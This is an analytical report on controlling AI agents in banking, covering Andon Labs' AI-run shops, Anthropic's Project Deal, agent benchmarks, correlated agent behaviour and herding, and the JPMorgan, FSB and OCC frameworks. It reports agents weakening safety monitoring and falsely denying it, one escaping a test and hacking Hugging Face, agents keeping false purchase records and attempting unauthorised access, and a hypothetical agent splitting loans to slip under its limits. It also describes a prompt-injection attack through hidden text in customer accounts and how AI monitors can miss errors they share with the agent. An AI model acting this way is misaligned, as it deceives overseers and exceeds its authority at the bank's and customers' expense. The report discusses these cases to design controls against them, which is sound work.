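Andon Labs went further in April 2026, when it opened a San Francisco shop called Andon Market and put an agent named Luna in charge. Luna received $100,000, a company card and an instruction to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Slashdot, citing SFGate, reports that by September the $100,000 was down to $60,000 and the shop's revenue was well below the cost of running the AI.

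There was no similar shop with a human manager for comparison, and many new shops lose money in their first five months. Luna's mistakes are more informative about how it works than the loss is. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A credit policy can't reliably limit an agent that may lose track of it, which is another reason to enforce limits in a separate system.

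The dismissal also shows that people made more of the decisions than some descriptions of the shop suggest. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs presents its shops and cafés as having no human decision-makers. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said of the original vending machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better," but he was more cautious about shops and cafés. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove.

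Before a conference in June, about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tried to trick another Andon Labs agent, which was buying supplies for the event. It rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff and claimed to authorise a purchase. But it couldn't keep up with dozens of simultaneous requests. It lost track of orders, recorded some items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before the event. A bank would think to test an agent with a forged letter, but false records would probably do the bank more damage. It could catch them only by comparing the agent's notes with the payment system's records.

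In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents negotiated with each other on behalf of employees who wanted to buy and sell personal belongings, and nobody approved deals during the run. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 for 69 employees, according to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. Anthropic ran four versions in parallel and, in two of them, randomly assigned people either a strong model, Opus 4.5, or a smaller one, Haiku 4.5, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*.

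Sellers with the stronger model earned $2.68 more per item, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. This advantage was around an eighth of the average deal price of about $22. Even so, people with the weaker model did not clearly notice that they were doing worse. A bank's agent might also lose a little on every deal with a counterparty that has a stronger model. No single deal would look like a mistake, so to detect these losses the bank would have to compare its prices with the prices other agents got in similar deals.

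### Agents' reliability at other work

These shops and markets used models that are now several generations old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this model, launched in September 2026, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took almost twice as long.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often judges rate AI agents' work on real freelance projects as at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra. Progress this fast makes the losses of 2025 a poor guide to what agents can do now, but the best model's work still fell short of the professional's in nearly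 three projects out of five. Freelance projects also vary widely, and an agent might do much better or worse at a particular task, such as reading a bakery's accounts.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of standard benchmarks, so a bank that chose between them on those scores would have missed the difference.

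The models also ranked their own output above better work by people. Together with the onion contract, this is a good reason not to let an agent grade its own loan decisions. A bank could repeat Epoch AI's test on a small scale by giving agents the documents its officers had for 50 finished credit files and asking senior staff to grade the results without knowing who produced them.

### Completing a task and staying within authority

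In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The agents were working inside a leading AI company, whose staff know the models better than any bank's staff would.

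A test of task success would not necessarily penalize an agent for breaking rules. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 loan files. One completes 900 and passes the other 100 to an officer because they exceed its limit. The other completes 960, but in 60 of those it splits a large loan into two smaller ones to get under the limit. The second agent scores higher on completed files even though it broke the rules. A more capable agent will not necessarily break fewer rules, because it may understand its limits better but may also find more ways around them.

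Banks therefore need to measure separately how often an agent exceeds its authority, using cases where it can finish the task only by doing so. In these cases, the agent should stop and ask. Ordinary files are poor evidence because they give the agent no reason to break a rule. To be 95% confident that an agent breaks its limits in fewer than one in a thousand such cases, a bank would need to test about 3,000 of them without a breach. The cases would also have to vary enough that the agent was not just passing the same test repeatedly.

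AI developers have begun to publish tests of this kind. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on computer tasks chosen because they were likely to provoke misbehaviour, and found that it produced fewer unintended outcomes than the other leading models tested. The result helps a bank choose between suppliers, but the test did not include the bank's lending limits, its databases or the way its staff phrase instructions. A vague instruction such as "clear the queue by Friday" may be enough to cause an unintended outcome.

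Access controls protect the bank even when the agent misreads an instruction. Under least privilege, a system gets only the access it needs for its approved task. An agent that prepares loan offers does not need to change the settings of the software that monitors it, so it should not be able to. Project Vend's second phase similarly withheld the means of payment from Claudius, which kept it from paying for any bad plan it made.

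### How similar models could act alike

In the BIS experiment, two banks each had $10 and owed each other two $1 payments. Either might also have to make an urgent $10 payment later in the day. Each time, o3 chose to delay the small payments.

| | Bank B sends | Bank B holds |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A sends | Each has $10; nothing is late | A has $8, B has $12; B's $2 is late |
| Bank A holds | A has $12, B has $8; A's $2 is late | Each has $10; $4 is late |

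If both banks send, the payments cancel out and each still has $10 for the urgent payment. They would have the same $10 if both held, but every payment would be late. Holding looks prudent when a bank tests its agent alone, because the test includes no other bank waiting for the money. When many banks hold back, the delays can spread until the payment system gridlocks. Aldasoro and Desai note that their agent considered only its own costs, and they list synchronised behaviour among the risks of wide adoption.

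Human cash managers have the same incentive to wait, but their habits vary, and some will send early. Banks that use similar models lose some of this variety. If agents at ten banks each wrongly hold payments on 2% of days, and their errors are independent, the chance that five or more do so on a given day is less than one in a million. If all ten use the same model, instructions and data, they could all hold payments on the same 2% of days, or about five working days a year. In both cases, each bank's own records would show a 2% error rate.

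Officials worried about this before AI agents existed. Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023) quotes a Bank of England staff blog post warning that opaque trading models at many firms would make markets harder to predict. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) notes that the OECD, the Financial Stability Board and the BIS have all since raised concerns about correlated model behaviour and dependence on outside suppliers. After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic warned that agents built on similar models may "go wrong for similar reasons."

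Even slight similarity in how agents act can greatly increase the reserves needed. *Machine Spirits* (2026) and other studies simulate trading, while *AgentBank* (2026) simulates a shared pool of money from which many AI agents make payments. When agents' demand came in correlated bursts, the pool needed 52–77% less idle money than separate wallets would. Pooling reduces idle money because agents rarely all need money at once. If the payments of *n* agents have the same standard deviation, and the correlation between any two is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the total is proportional to √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*). For 100 independent agents, the pool needs a safety buffer a tenth as large as 100 separate buffers combined. A correlation of 0.1 raises that to a third, and a correlation of 0.5 to about 70%. The same calculation would apply to a bank whose customers let agents move their deposits,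 because its reserves also depend on customers not all withdrawing together.

### Evidence on herding

Herding means following what others do instead of acting on one's own information, and it can be perfectly sensible for each person. Suppose each investor has private information about a share that is right 70% of the time, and the share's price is fixed. The first two investors have favourable information and buy. The third has unfavourable information, but it cancels out only one of the two favourable signals, so there is still a 70% chance that the share is good. The third investor buys, and so does everyone after that, whatever their own information suggests. The crowd then rests on just two opinions. If the share is in fact bad, there is a 9% chance that both of those were wrong. (In a real market, the price would rise with each purchase, which makes joining in less attractive.)

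*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a US Federal Reserve staff paper, repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied mainly on their private information and followed market trends less than people had. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI investment advice could lead to fewer bubbles caused by herding. The results are evidence against the simplest version of the worry about AI herding, that models will copy each other because they learned from human writing about markets.

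However, the models did herd when Hansen and Lee explicitly guided them to maximise profit. They call this optimal herding, because it is sensible in the same way as the third investor's purchase, and they think it could improve market discipline but still carry risks for stability. A trading firm would almost certainly tell its agent to make money, so this less reassuring version of the experiment is closer to how firms would use one. The models also showed some human biases. Haoyang Liu, who discussed the study at a conference, explained in his slides, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, why AI could either increase or reduce herding.

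*Machine Spirits* is more pessimistic. It reports that markets with language-model traders can behave in many different ways, which makes bubbles hard to predict, and that models seeking to maximise earnings may make prices more volatile. Both studies, however, found more cause for concern when agents pursued profit. In a November 2025 speech, a Federal Reserve official concluded that generative AI in trading could make the financial system either more or less stable.

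Institutions can also act alike without herding. In a herding experiment, participants get different private information, so a model that relies on its own information behaves differently from the others. Banks that buy the same news feed and model have much less private information. Their agents could all sell at once without observing each other, and a test for herding would not detect this. The danger is probably greatest when agents trade on public news. It is smaller when a bank bases loans on its own customers' payment records, which other banks cannot see, although a recession would change many of those records at the same time.

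### What one bank's tests can show

A bank can test whether its agent copies other firms by giving it the same information with and without reports of what those firms are doing. It should repeat the test with the exact instructions it plans to use, because a profit target changed the results in Hansen and Lee's experiment. It can also run ten copies of its agent as ten imaginary banks to see whether they all hold back payments or sell the same assets after a market shock. This second test is close to a worst case, because real competitors will use a mixture of models and instructions.

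The bank could run another supplier's model on the same scenarios to see how much variety it would gain by switching. If the two models make the same choice in 95 of 100 scenarios, including the same mistakes, changing supplier would add cost and very little protection. If they often differ, the bank could send the cases where they disagree to a person. This would also help catch ordinary errors, such as the onion contract, that a second copy of the same model might miss.

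None of these tests shows which models the other banks use, what instructions they give those models, or how much they own of the assets that everyone might sell. A supervisor is better placed to find out. It could send identical scenarios to every large bank, collect the agents' proposed actions before any money moves, and add them up. Aldasoro and Desai suggest building a simulator in which many agents share one payment system, so that supervisors can see how each agent's choices affect the others.

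The bank can still limit its own contribution by capping how much its agent may sell, or how many payments it may hold, within an hour. But the caps and stop conditions also need to differ somewhat between banks. If every bank's agent stops lending when share prices fall by 5%, borrowers can't get credit anywhere that afternoon, even though each bank's control worked as planned.

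## JPMorgan's controls for AI agents and the Financial Stability Board's practices

In tests, AI agents have lost track of written policies, kept false records and taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them. A bank that uses agents needs controls that still work when an agent fails in ways like these. JPMorgan Chase proposed eight such controls in July 2026, in a letter to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which had asked for comments on draft guidance. The FSB published the final guidance on 15 October, with 12 practices that cover every kind of AI. Neither the letter nor the guidance binds any bank.

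JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* describes a framework that the bank is still building for more advanced agents. The letter contains no error rates, incidents or test results, so it shows how one large bank is approaching the problem but not whether the controls work. It also describes no particular agent. As a hypothetical example, a smaller bank might build one to handle small firms' requests for larger credit lines. A bakery with a £20,000 line asks for £35,000 to stock up before Christmas. The agent reads the request, looks up the bakery's payment history, asks the owner for recent accounts, runs the scoring model and decides on a new limit.

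### Eight practices applied to one credit request

The agent has its own identifier, which the bank's systems attach to everything it does. If it used a loan officer's login instead, the records would show that the officer had raised the credit line. JPMorgan Chase also recommends recording who started, configured and approved an agent, which tools it used and what triggered each action. These records don't prevent mistakes, but they help staff reconstruct them. If the bakery defaults a year later, staff can look up which accounts the agent read, what score the model gave and which version of the agent was running. They can then find every other customer whose request that version handled.

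Containment limits what the agent can reach. The bank might run it in a closed environment connected to the credit database, the scoring model and an email gateway, with no route to the open internet or the payroll system. A malfunction would then be less likely to spread. But the bank would lose some information, since the agent couldn't look up the bakery's reviews or check whether its landlord has advertised the shop to let.

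Within that environment, the agent still needs defined authority. JPMorgan Chase distinguishes between agents that act under their own identity, agents that represent a person, and agents with privileged access to systems. An agent that represented an officer with a £50,000 lending limit might inherit the whole limit, even if nobody had tested it on loans that large. If the agent acts under its own identity, the bank can give it a limit of £5,000. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent can read the file of a customer who has an open request and change that customer's credit limit, but it can't send money, edit the scoring model or browse other customers' files.

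The fourth practice applies zero trust, a security approach in which a system checks each action instead of trusting whoever or whatever requested it. A separate program sits between the agent and the credit system. Before any credit limit changes, the program confirms that the request is genuine, the increase is within the agent's authority and the day's total is below a cap of, say, £100,000.

This matters because documents from customers can contain hidden instructions to the agent, a trick known as prompt injection. The bakery's accounts could include white text on a white background that instructs AI systems to approve the largest possible increase. If the agent obeys and tries to add £30,000, the program blocks it because no officer has approved the amount. If the hidden text specifies £4,900, the increase goes through. A fraudster who sent the same document from 50 shell companies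 would get £100,000 a day instead of £245,000. The checks limit the damage from the agent's bad decisions without improving its decisions.

JPMorgan Chase suggests setting escalation boundaries according to an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and effect outside the bank. Some actions would be off limits, and others would need approval from one or two people. The letter gives no amounts, so the limits below are illustrative. Each counts all the increases a customer has had in the past year, so that the agent can't avoid a limit by splitting a large increase into smaller ones.

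| Action, by how easily the bank can undo it | Up to £5,000 | £5,001 to £25,000 | Over £25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily: draft an offer for staff to read | Agent acts alone | Agent acts alone | Agent acts alone |
| Partly: raise a line that the customer draws in stages | Agent acts; staff check one in 20 | One officer approves | Two officers approve |
| Hardly at all: raise a line and pay out the increase at once | One officer approves | Two officers approve | Agent may not do this |
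| Hard for the customer to undo: refuse a request or cut a line | One officer approves | One officer approves | Two officers approve |

The bakery wants another £15,000 and will draw it in stages, so one officer has to approve it. The separate program should work out which cell of the table applies, because an agent that misjudged the amount would also misjudge whether to ask for approval. Other reasons to escalate, such as accounts that look forged, are hard to write into a fixed program, so the bank has to rely on the agent to ask for help and should test how often it does.

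JPMorgan Chase recommends testing the whole workflow, including the intermediate steps, before launch and during use, because checking the scoring model alone would miss much of what could go wrong. For example, the agent might read the bakery's accounts for the wrong year but still arrive at a sensible limit, so a test of only the limit would miss the error. The bank could also count how many records the agent opens for each request. A rise in the average from 10 to 40 would show that something had changed, even if no loan had gone bad.

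Testers should also try to make riskier agents exceed their authority. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a large life insurer, one of the FSB's case studies, that found its agents could be manipulated. During testing, agents tried to access systems they had no permission to use, and one tried to delete data files. This is among the better evidence for this kind of testing, since ordinary credit requests would probably never have exposed the problem.

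The bank needs to be able to stop some of the agent's actions as well as shut it off entirely. For example, staff might withdraw its power to raise limits but let it go on drafting offers. JPMorgan Chase also recommends planning for failures in the systems an agent depends on. If the credit bureau stops responding, a badly designed agent might retry thousands of times, or assume that a customer has no debts because the records are missing. A better one would pause and pass the file to an officer.

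The bank must then have enough officers to work without the agent. If it receives 300 requests a day and an officer can handle 20, it needs 15 officers. If it has kept only five, the backlog grows by 200 requests a day. Those five may also be out of practice after two years of checking drafts. DIGIT lists workforce deskilling among the risks in the FSB's final report, though it was not among those in the June draft. The bank could have officers decide a few requests each week without the agent, which would keep up their skills and let the bank compare their decisions with the agent's.

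The last practice is to name a human owner, perhaps the head of small-business lending, who answers for the agent's approved use, its controls and its important decisions. JPMorgan Chase separates this accountability from oversight, the work of monitoring the agent and stepping in. Naming an owner achieves little if that person has no power to turn the agent off or no budget for the officers who would replace it. (Whether the owner is also personally liable is a matter for national law.)

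Containment, least privilege and the checks at the moment of action are probably the most dependable of the eight practices, because they hold even when the agent misreads its instructions. However, the letter sets no standard for the quality of an agent's decisions. A bank could adopt every practice and still lose money steadily on £4,000 increases for firms that were about to fail. To find out whether the agent lends well, the bank would still need to compare it fairly with its loan officers.

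### The FSB's 12 practices

JPMorgan Chase wrote mainly about controlling an agent once a bank has decided to use one. The FSB's practices start before that decision, with the board, and also cover older kinds of AI. The table uses DIGIT's list of the final practices and applies each to the credit-line agent.

| FSB practice | For the credit-line agent | Nearest JPMorgan practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | The board decides whether agents may grant credit at all | None |
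| 2. Governance and accountability | The lending team runs the agent and independent staff check it | Named human owner |
| 3. AI risk management | The bank keeps an inventory of agents, their tools and their permitted uses | Traceable identity |
| 4. Organisational adaptability | Managers revise the limits after incidents and near misses | Continuing validation |
| 5. Risk assessment | Staff rate how important the task is and how much harm the agent could do | None of the eight, but the letter makes it the first step |
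| 6. Technology selection | The bank asks whether a simpler system would do | None |
| 7. Data governance | Staff check where the accounts and payment data come from | None |
| 8. Explainability and transparency | The bank can tell the bakery why it refused | Traceable identity, in part |
| 9. Performance management | Staff set acceptable error rates and keep testing | Continuing validation |
| 10. Human oversight | Officers approve the larger increases | Escalation boundaries; means of halting |
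| 11. Cyber and ICT security | Security staff limit access and test for hidden instructions | Containment; least privilege; checks at the moment of action |
| 12. Third-party risk management | The supplier warns the bank before it changes the model | None of the eight, but the letter asks for more from suppliers |

JPMorgan Chase relies on its existing risk management for much of this work, so the gaps in the last column don't mean that it neglects those subjects. But the sixth practice could change the design of the credit-line agent. In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board accepted less explainable AI for some fraud detection and suggested that credit decisions may need more explanation. If extra controls can't make up for an opaque system, a bank should consider a clearer one, even if it performs worse. The bank in the example could use the agent to collect the bakery's documents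 and the scoring model, whose results are easier to explain, to set the limit.

In one of the FSB's case studies, a large international bank expected a new machine-learning model to do better than the conventional model it used in trading. In tests, the new model was not consistently better, and its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed it and kept the old model. Most of the FSB's other examples are self-reported successes, so this one is a useful reminder that institutions should be prepared to stop a project if it tests poorly.

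The draft also separates how important a task is from how much harm an agent could do. An agent that sorts incoming post has a minor task, but if it can open every customer's records, it could cause a serious data breach. A bank that ranked its agents only by the importance of their tasks would give this one the lightest controls.

To control the reuse of agents, some banks certify each one for defined purposes and record its permitted scope, according to the FSB. If the mortgage team wanted to borrow the credit-line agent, its certificate would show that nobody had approved it for mortgages. Practices 3 and 5 could catch the problem before the agent reached a customer, whereas a check when the agent acts would catch it only if someone had written a rule that covered this case.

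Between June and October, the FSB revised its guidance on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune describes a call for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses. The June draft already suggested approval for high-risk actions, so the FSB's call for clear rules on when approval is needed was more a change of emphasis than a new idea. Several incidents had worried policymakers in the meantime, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

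### Choosing a form of oversight and changing it

Sound Practice 10, the FSB's advice on human oversight, would have a bank choose the form of oversight based on how important and risky a use is, how autonomous and explainable the system is, and what is technically feasible. The June draft set out six common forms: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, human-in-command, the kill switch, AI-in-the-loop and contestability. AI-in-the-loop means that software helps people with the monitoring, for example by alerting them when an agent's accuracy drops. Contestability means that customers can appeal to a person.

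A bank can combine these forms of oversight for one agent. In the example, an officer approves the bakery's £15,000 increase, so that decision is human-in-the-loop. Increases up to £5,000 are human-on-the-loop, whether staff watch them as they happen or check a sample later. Human-in-command applies to the agent as a whole, because managers set its limits and decide how much it may do alone. Customers can appeal any refusal, though this helps only those who do.

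The FSB considers any form of oversight effective only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. For example, an officer whose bonus depends on the number of files cleared earns less by reading them carefully. The June draft suggested performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions, and monitoring by staff who did not help build the system.

The right form can change as the agent's record grows or its performance drops. The FSB recommends defining triggers for the change in advance, based on performance measures or user requests. A customer's request for a person is a simple trigger, but a performance trigger needs more thought because even a good agent will perform poorly in some weeks.

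Suppose staff check 100 of the agent's small increases each week for mistakes they can spot at once, such as a misread turnover figure. The agent normally makes such a mistake in 1% of files. If two mistakes in a week were enough to bring back human approval, the bank would bring it back needlessly about one week in four. If it took four mistakes, this would happen about once a year. If the true error rate rose to 5%, the four-mistake trigger would have a 74% chance of going off in the first week and a 93% chance of going off within two weeks.

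Tightening oversight can be automatic, since the worst result is some unnecessary work for officers. The agent's owner should decide whether to relax it again, after staff have found the cause. The trigger in this example would not detect an agent that read every figure correctly but lent to the wrong firms, because defaults take much longer to appear.

To detect rubber-stamping, both JPMorgan Chase and the FSB recommend studying patterns in what reviewers approve and override. Approving everything can be a sign that reviewers aren't paying attention, and constant overriding can be a sign that the agent's behaviour doesn't match the bank's aims, but neither pattern is proof.

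Comparing reviewers makes the patterns more informative. If the bank assigns files at random, two officers who each review 200 should find similar numbers of problems. Suppose one changes 12 of the agent's proposals and the other changes one. If both were equally likely to make changes, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 300 times. The bank still doesn't know who is right, since the first officer may be overriding needlessly. A senior colleague could find out by rereading the 12 changed files and a sample of the second officer's approvals, without seeing either officer's decisions. Planting files with known errors would test both officers directly.

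### The agent that proposes fraud rules

One of the FSB's clearest examples of human-in-the-loop oversight is a bank whose AI agent assesses how serious each new fraud pattern is and proposes card-fraud rules for analysts to approve. The bank's own staff built the agent in three months. Its earlier AI already monitored more than 80 million signals a day, from card payments to customers' behaviour in the bank's app. The agent contributed to three quarters of the card-fraud rules, and half-year fraud losses fell by more than 20% from a year earlier.

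An analyst's approval of a rule has wider effects than an officer's approval of one loan, because software then applies the rule to individual payments without human review. A rule that covers two million payments a day and wrongly stops one in a thousand would disrupt 2,000 payments daily. Before approving a rule, an analyst should see how many genuine payments it would have blocked last month, as well as how much fraud it would have caught.

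The fall in losses doesn't show how much the agent achieved, because other things also changed during the year. Suppose losses fell from £50 million to £40 million. If fraud at similar banks fell by 12% over the same period, this bank's losses might have dropped to £44 million anyway, only £4 million above the actual figure. If fraud elsewhere rose by 10%, its losses might have reached £55 million, a difference of £15 million. The FSB's case study includes no such comparison. Even with one, the difference would reflect the combined effect of the agent, the analysts, the older monitoring system and the thousands of fraud warnings that the bank sends to customers each day.

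The three-quarters figure is hard to interpret too. It covers rules the agent helped update as well as those it helped create, so a rule counts even if the agent only adjusted a threshold. The analysts might also have written many of the same rules themselves a few days later, in which case the agent's contribution was the fraud stopped during those days. That could still be worth a lot, because fraudsters tend to exploit a new weakness quickly.

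The bank could measure the effect of the rules by running a random selection of them silently for two weeks, recording which payments each rule would have stopped but letting them through. If a rule picks out 1,000 payments and 200 prove fraudulent, the bank knows how much money the rule would have saved and that it would have stopped 800 legitimate payments. The cost of the trial is the fraud that gets through. To isolate the agent's effect, the bank could randomly assign some types of fraud to analysts who have the agent and others to analysts who don't, then compare the losses and response times. Fraudsters who switched from one type to another would make the comparison less accurate, but it would still be much better evidence than a comparison with last year.

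### Treating agents as employees

In June, the FSB suggested that banks with growing numbers of agents adapt their personnel procedures and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The idea has some appeal because banks already know how to give a new employee an identity, a manager, a spending limit and access to a few systems, and how to withdraw them when the employee leaves. The credit-line agent needs all of these, and loan officers' lending limits are a good starting point for its own.

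JPMorgan Chase objected to the label. It accepted that some controls would resemble those for employees, but wanted banks to focus on what they need to trace actions and assign responsibility. The FSB dropped the recommendation from its final guidance. According to The Express Tribune, the FSB now advises firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

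This seems the right decision. A bank that thinks of an agent as an employee may assume that it will ask about an odd instruction, or that it will keep working well because it has done so for a year. Neither assumption is safe for software that a supplier can change overnight. If an agent has a job title and a performance review, staff may also start to blame it for a bad loan, when the people who set its limits are responsible. The practical controls don't depend on the employee label, and the FSB's June draft listed agent identifiers and least privilege separately from it.

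### What suppliers should disclose

A bank that buys its agent can't carry out all eight practices alone. It may be unable to see the model's settings, choose when to update it or return to an earlier version. JPMorgan Chase therefore wants policymakers to expect minimum controls from suppliers, and enough information for customers to test and oversee the agents they buy. It thinks this could speed up safe adoption and make controls more consistent across the industry.

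The FSB's draft put more of the burden on banks. Under the draft, a bank that can't control a model's configuration should use contracts to get timely information from the supplier and add its own controls. It should also ask how closely people at the supplier oversee new versions. JPMorgan Chase can probably negotiate such terms, but a small lender may have to accept a standard contract or go without the model. This difference is a good argument for common minimum requirements. However, it is unclear who would enforce those requirements, because the FSB coordinates financial authorities, many of which have little direct power over AI developers.

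Suppliers also have legitimate reasons for some secrecy. A full description of an agent's safeguards would help people who want to get around them, and training methods are valuable to competitors. The bank in the example could manage without either. It mainly needs notice before the model changes, a version number in every record, prompt reports of incidents at other customers, and a few weeks to test the new version while still using the old one. The supplier could provide all of these without revealing how the model works.

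### Using AI to monitor AI

Nobody can read every step taken by an agent that handles thousands of requests a day. In June, the FSB accepted that AI may have to do some of the monitoring, but insisted that institutions and individuals remain ultimately accountable. Some members of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, were experimenting with "AI as a judge" of other AI systems, according to a May 2026 IOSCO report cited in The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

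The main objection is that the monitor may share the agent's weaknesses, as the supervising agent in Anthropic's shop did. Suppose the credit-line agent makes 20 bad approvals in every 1,000, and the monitor catches 80% of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise all 20, four get through. If half come from a blind spot that both systems share, it catches only eight and 12 get through. If it also flags 5% of the good files by mistake, it sends 57 files to an officer. That is still far better than asking the officer to read all 1,000 in an afternoon, as long as nobody assumes the other 943 are sound.

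The bank should use fixed rules wherever possible, because a program that compares £5,100 with a £5,000 limit needs no judgement and no argument can change its result. An AI monitor is more useful for questions that are hard to put into rules, such as whether the agent's email misled the bakery about its interest rate. The monitor should preferably run on a different supplier's model from the agent's, and the agent must not be able to change the monitor's settings. The bank can measure how much the monitor misses by having people check a random sample of the files it did not flag.

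JPMorgan Chase similarly counts automated monitoring as a form of oversight but regards human approval as an important safeguard for irreversible or high-impact actions. The disagreement is over which actions need that approval. A bank with a large backlog has a reason to rate more and more of its actions as low-impact, so staff outside the lending team should set the categories.

### How detailed the guidance should be

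The FSB calls its practices a menu and does not intend them as an international standard. JPMorgan Chase supports a flexible approach, with enough detail to be useful but with illustrative practices rather than fixed technical requirements, because many controls for agents are new and still changing. That concern is reasonable, but the bank was less worried about rigid requirements for suppliers, for whom it requested minimum controls.

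Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, warned that a voluntary menu of practices could become a document that "validates whatever an institution was already doing". Firms choose which practices to adopt and have a commercial reason to move quickly. A bank could truthfully report that it had considered all 12 practices even if it had adopted only the cheapest parts of each.

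The practices are not legally binding, but *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, predicts that they will influence how supervisors work. A bank that ignored them might then have to explain why after a failure.

Some requirements can be strict without dictating technology. Stephen T, who responded to the consultation as an individual, proposed that firms design, measure and test their ability to deactivate important or high-risk agents, with a target time from the decision to full deactivation. Suppose the bank in the example sets a target of 10 minutes. In a drill, staff switch off the agent's main login at once, but the agent keeps raising credit lines for four hours through a forgotten second login. The bank would still have met any rule that only required a kill switch. A supervisor could require the drill and a record of how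 long deactivation took, without setting the same target for every bank.

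## The US bank supervisor's framework for judging AI use

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises America's national banks, including JPMorgan Chase's main bank. The FSB can only recommend practices, but the OCC's examiners can ask to see a bank's AI agents, test results and incident records. In April 2026, the OCC and two other regulators left agents out of their new guidance on models. In November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework that covers agents.

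### From SR 11-7 to Bulletin 2026-54

Model risk management is how a bank tests, approves and monitors its models. For 15 years, American banks based theirs on guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011, usually called SR 11-7. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had trusted models that underestimated how many investments could fail together, and too few independent people had questioned the results. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner, an independent validator, performance thresholds and regular monitoring, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

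On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. It leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for not following it. The OCC (2026) said the change was part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations on risk.

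SR 26-2 also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank would probably not have to treat software like Knight Capital's order router as a model, despite the damage such software can do.

The agencies said they would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including AI agents. In May the OCC warned in its half-yearly risk report that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber attacks on banks. Goodwin, a law firm, saw the report as a sign that guidance was coming, in its commentary *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). State regulators moved first, when their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks,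 but most of those are small.

The OCC followed on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced the framework for its examiners. Despite the title, the framework covers the AI that banks already use. Following an executive order, the OCC (2026) now uses "super intelligence" for everything it used to call artificial intelligence. (AI researchers usually reserve the word for systems far more capable than people.)

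The framework sets no binding requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks also do not have to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an AI agent makes bad loans, for example, the bank can manage that as part of its credit risk.

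### The six pillars

The OCC groups 16 topics into six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes what a bank might do under each.

To document a system's purpose, the bank may record what the system is and isn't for, who or what can start it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. If a bank records that an agent "helps with small-business lending", an examiner can't tell whether the agent may send a refusal. Recording that it "drafts refusal letters for an officer to send" would make clear that it may not.

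The risk pillar covers what would happen if the system made a mistake. The bank may assess each use before launch and again after any material change, so an agent that moves from drafting letters to sending them would need a new assessment even if its software stayed the same.

The control pillar covers ways of preventing harmful actions, such as human approval, validation and cybersecurity. An examiner may consider whether a model gives different answers to the same question and how often it changes. A yearly check that suits a stable scoring model could miss several versions of an agent. The pillar also covers data that the system creates. If an agent wrongly notes that a bakery missed a payment, the note could count against the bakery when it next applies for credit.

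For oversight, the bank decides who monitors a system and who is accountable for it. Monitoring may cover average performance and also rare events that could do serious harm. An agent that handles 99.9% of payments correctly has a good average, but the remaining 0.1% could include a £2 million payment to the wrong company.

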